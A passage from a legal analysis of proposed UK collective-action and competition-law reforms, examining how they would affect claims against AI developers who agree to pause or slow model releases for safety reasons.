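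The department was concerned about cases such as the Stagecoach settlement, in which less than £216,000 reached passengers while more than £10 million went to lawyers, funders and other advisers. Hogan, Crawford and Sutton-MacGregor warn in *A new direction for UK collective actions?* that a higher bar could also deter people with genuine claims. The department wants defendants to help contact and pay class members, which AI developers could easily do through their customers' accounts.

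#### Damages-based agreements

The department would also let lawyers and funders in opt-out cases take a percentage of the damages, which the law has prohibited since the regime began. The department hopes more competition between funders will make smaller claims viable.

The reform would probably not make a typical subscriber claim worth funding. On the earlier figures, a funder that spent £20 million would need an award of about £176 million to break even, nearly three times the highest loss in the worked example. Damages-based agreements might therefore attract funding for claims worth between about £176 million and the current £500 million threshold, such as a claim over a long slowdown that affected thousands of business customers. If the lawyers also worked for a share of the damages, the funder would need to invest less and the minimum might fall further.

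Under the proposed reforms, the CAT would say at certification what return for the funder seemed reasonable, and funders would normally receive their money before class members did. This would reduce the kind of uncertainty that led to the dispute over *Merricks*. BCLP points out that an estimate of the return based on the sum claimed may be of little use if the case settles for a small fraction of that sum.

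Developers would gain the ability to make a settlement offer with automatic costs consequences if the class representative unreasonably held out for more. This could put particular pressure on a claimant in a case about a pause, where the loss might turn out to be almost nothing. The CAT could also require mediation after the experts had exchanged reports.

#### Immunity for the first company to report

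The first company to report a cartel before any investigation begins receives immunity from fines. These reports fell from an average of 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight a year in 2022–24, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. The department proposes to give the company immunity from damages as well, unless victims could not recover their money from the other cartel members.

The proposal could undermine a secret slowdown, though probably not a published one. Suppose three developers caused a £30 million loss and one reported the others. The other two might have to pay the whole amount. Each developer would have a reason to report first, so a pact that depended on trust might collapse even if it was reducing a real danger.

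It also matters whether the immunity would apply if the CMA received a report but took no action. Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) calls for the immunity to cover standalone claims and to protect the company's current and former directors and employees.

#### Redress through the CMA

The CMA would be able to order companies that broke competition law to set up a compensation scheme, or accept their binding promise to do so. Companies have been able to propose a voluntary scheme under statute since 2015, but none has used this option.

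A scheme could cost developers less than a long trial, particularly if customers who accepted payment gave up any further claim. The department is considering a presumed level of overcharge to make compensation easier to calculate. This would suit a cartel that raised prices better than a pause that delayed a product. If officials applied a presumed 10% to the £600 million in the earlier example, developers would owe £60 million even if most subscribers had hardly noticed the delay. The department expects the CMA to use schemes mainly in straightforward cases, so a disputed AI pause might not qualify.

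#### What happens next

The consultation closed on 25 September, and law firms and the legal press had reported no government response by early December. Peter Kyle, the business secretary who approved the proposals, was leaving office when the department published them. The Law Gazette wrote that reform would depend on the new lord chancellor, and Hogan and colleagues doubted it would be a priority for Andy Burnham's new government. Developers should assess a pact under the existing rules, but a claim over a pact signed now might not reach certification until after the rules have changed.

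Together, the proposals would reduce the risk from small consumer claims and might increase it from larger ones. They would do little to protect a safety agreement from a rival or business customer suing for its own losses, because such a claimant does not need certification.

### The Law Commission's consumer project

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is examining whether people should be able to bring class actions under consumer law. It expected to start work in autumn 2026 and asked for initial views by 30 October, according to *Consumer class actions* (2026) on its website. A consultation paper will follow. Its *Consumer Class Actions Project Terms of Reference* (2026) cover opt-in and opt-out claims, funding and lessons from the competition regime, but not changes to consumers' underlying rights.

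A new regime could expose developers to claims that do not depend on an agreement between them. Suppose a company sold annual subscriptions by promising that a new model would be released in January, after it had decided to wait until July. Subscribers might argue that the promise was misleading, whether the company had made that decision alone or with its rivals. Developers could reduce this risk by announcing a pause promptly and offering refunds to customers who had paid for the delayed model.
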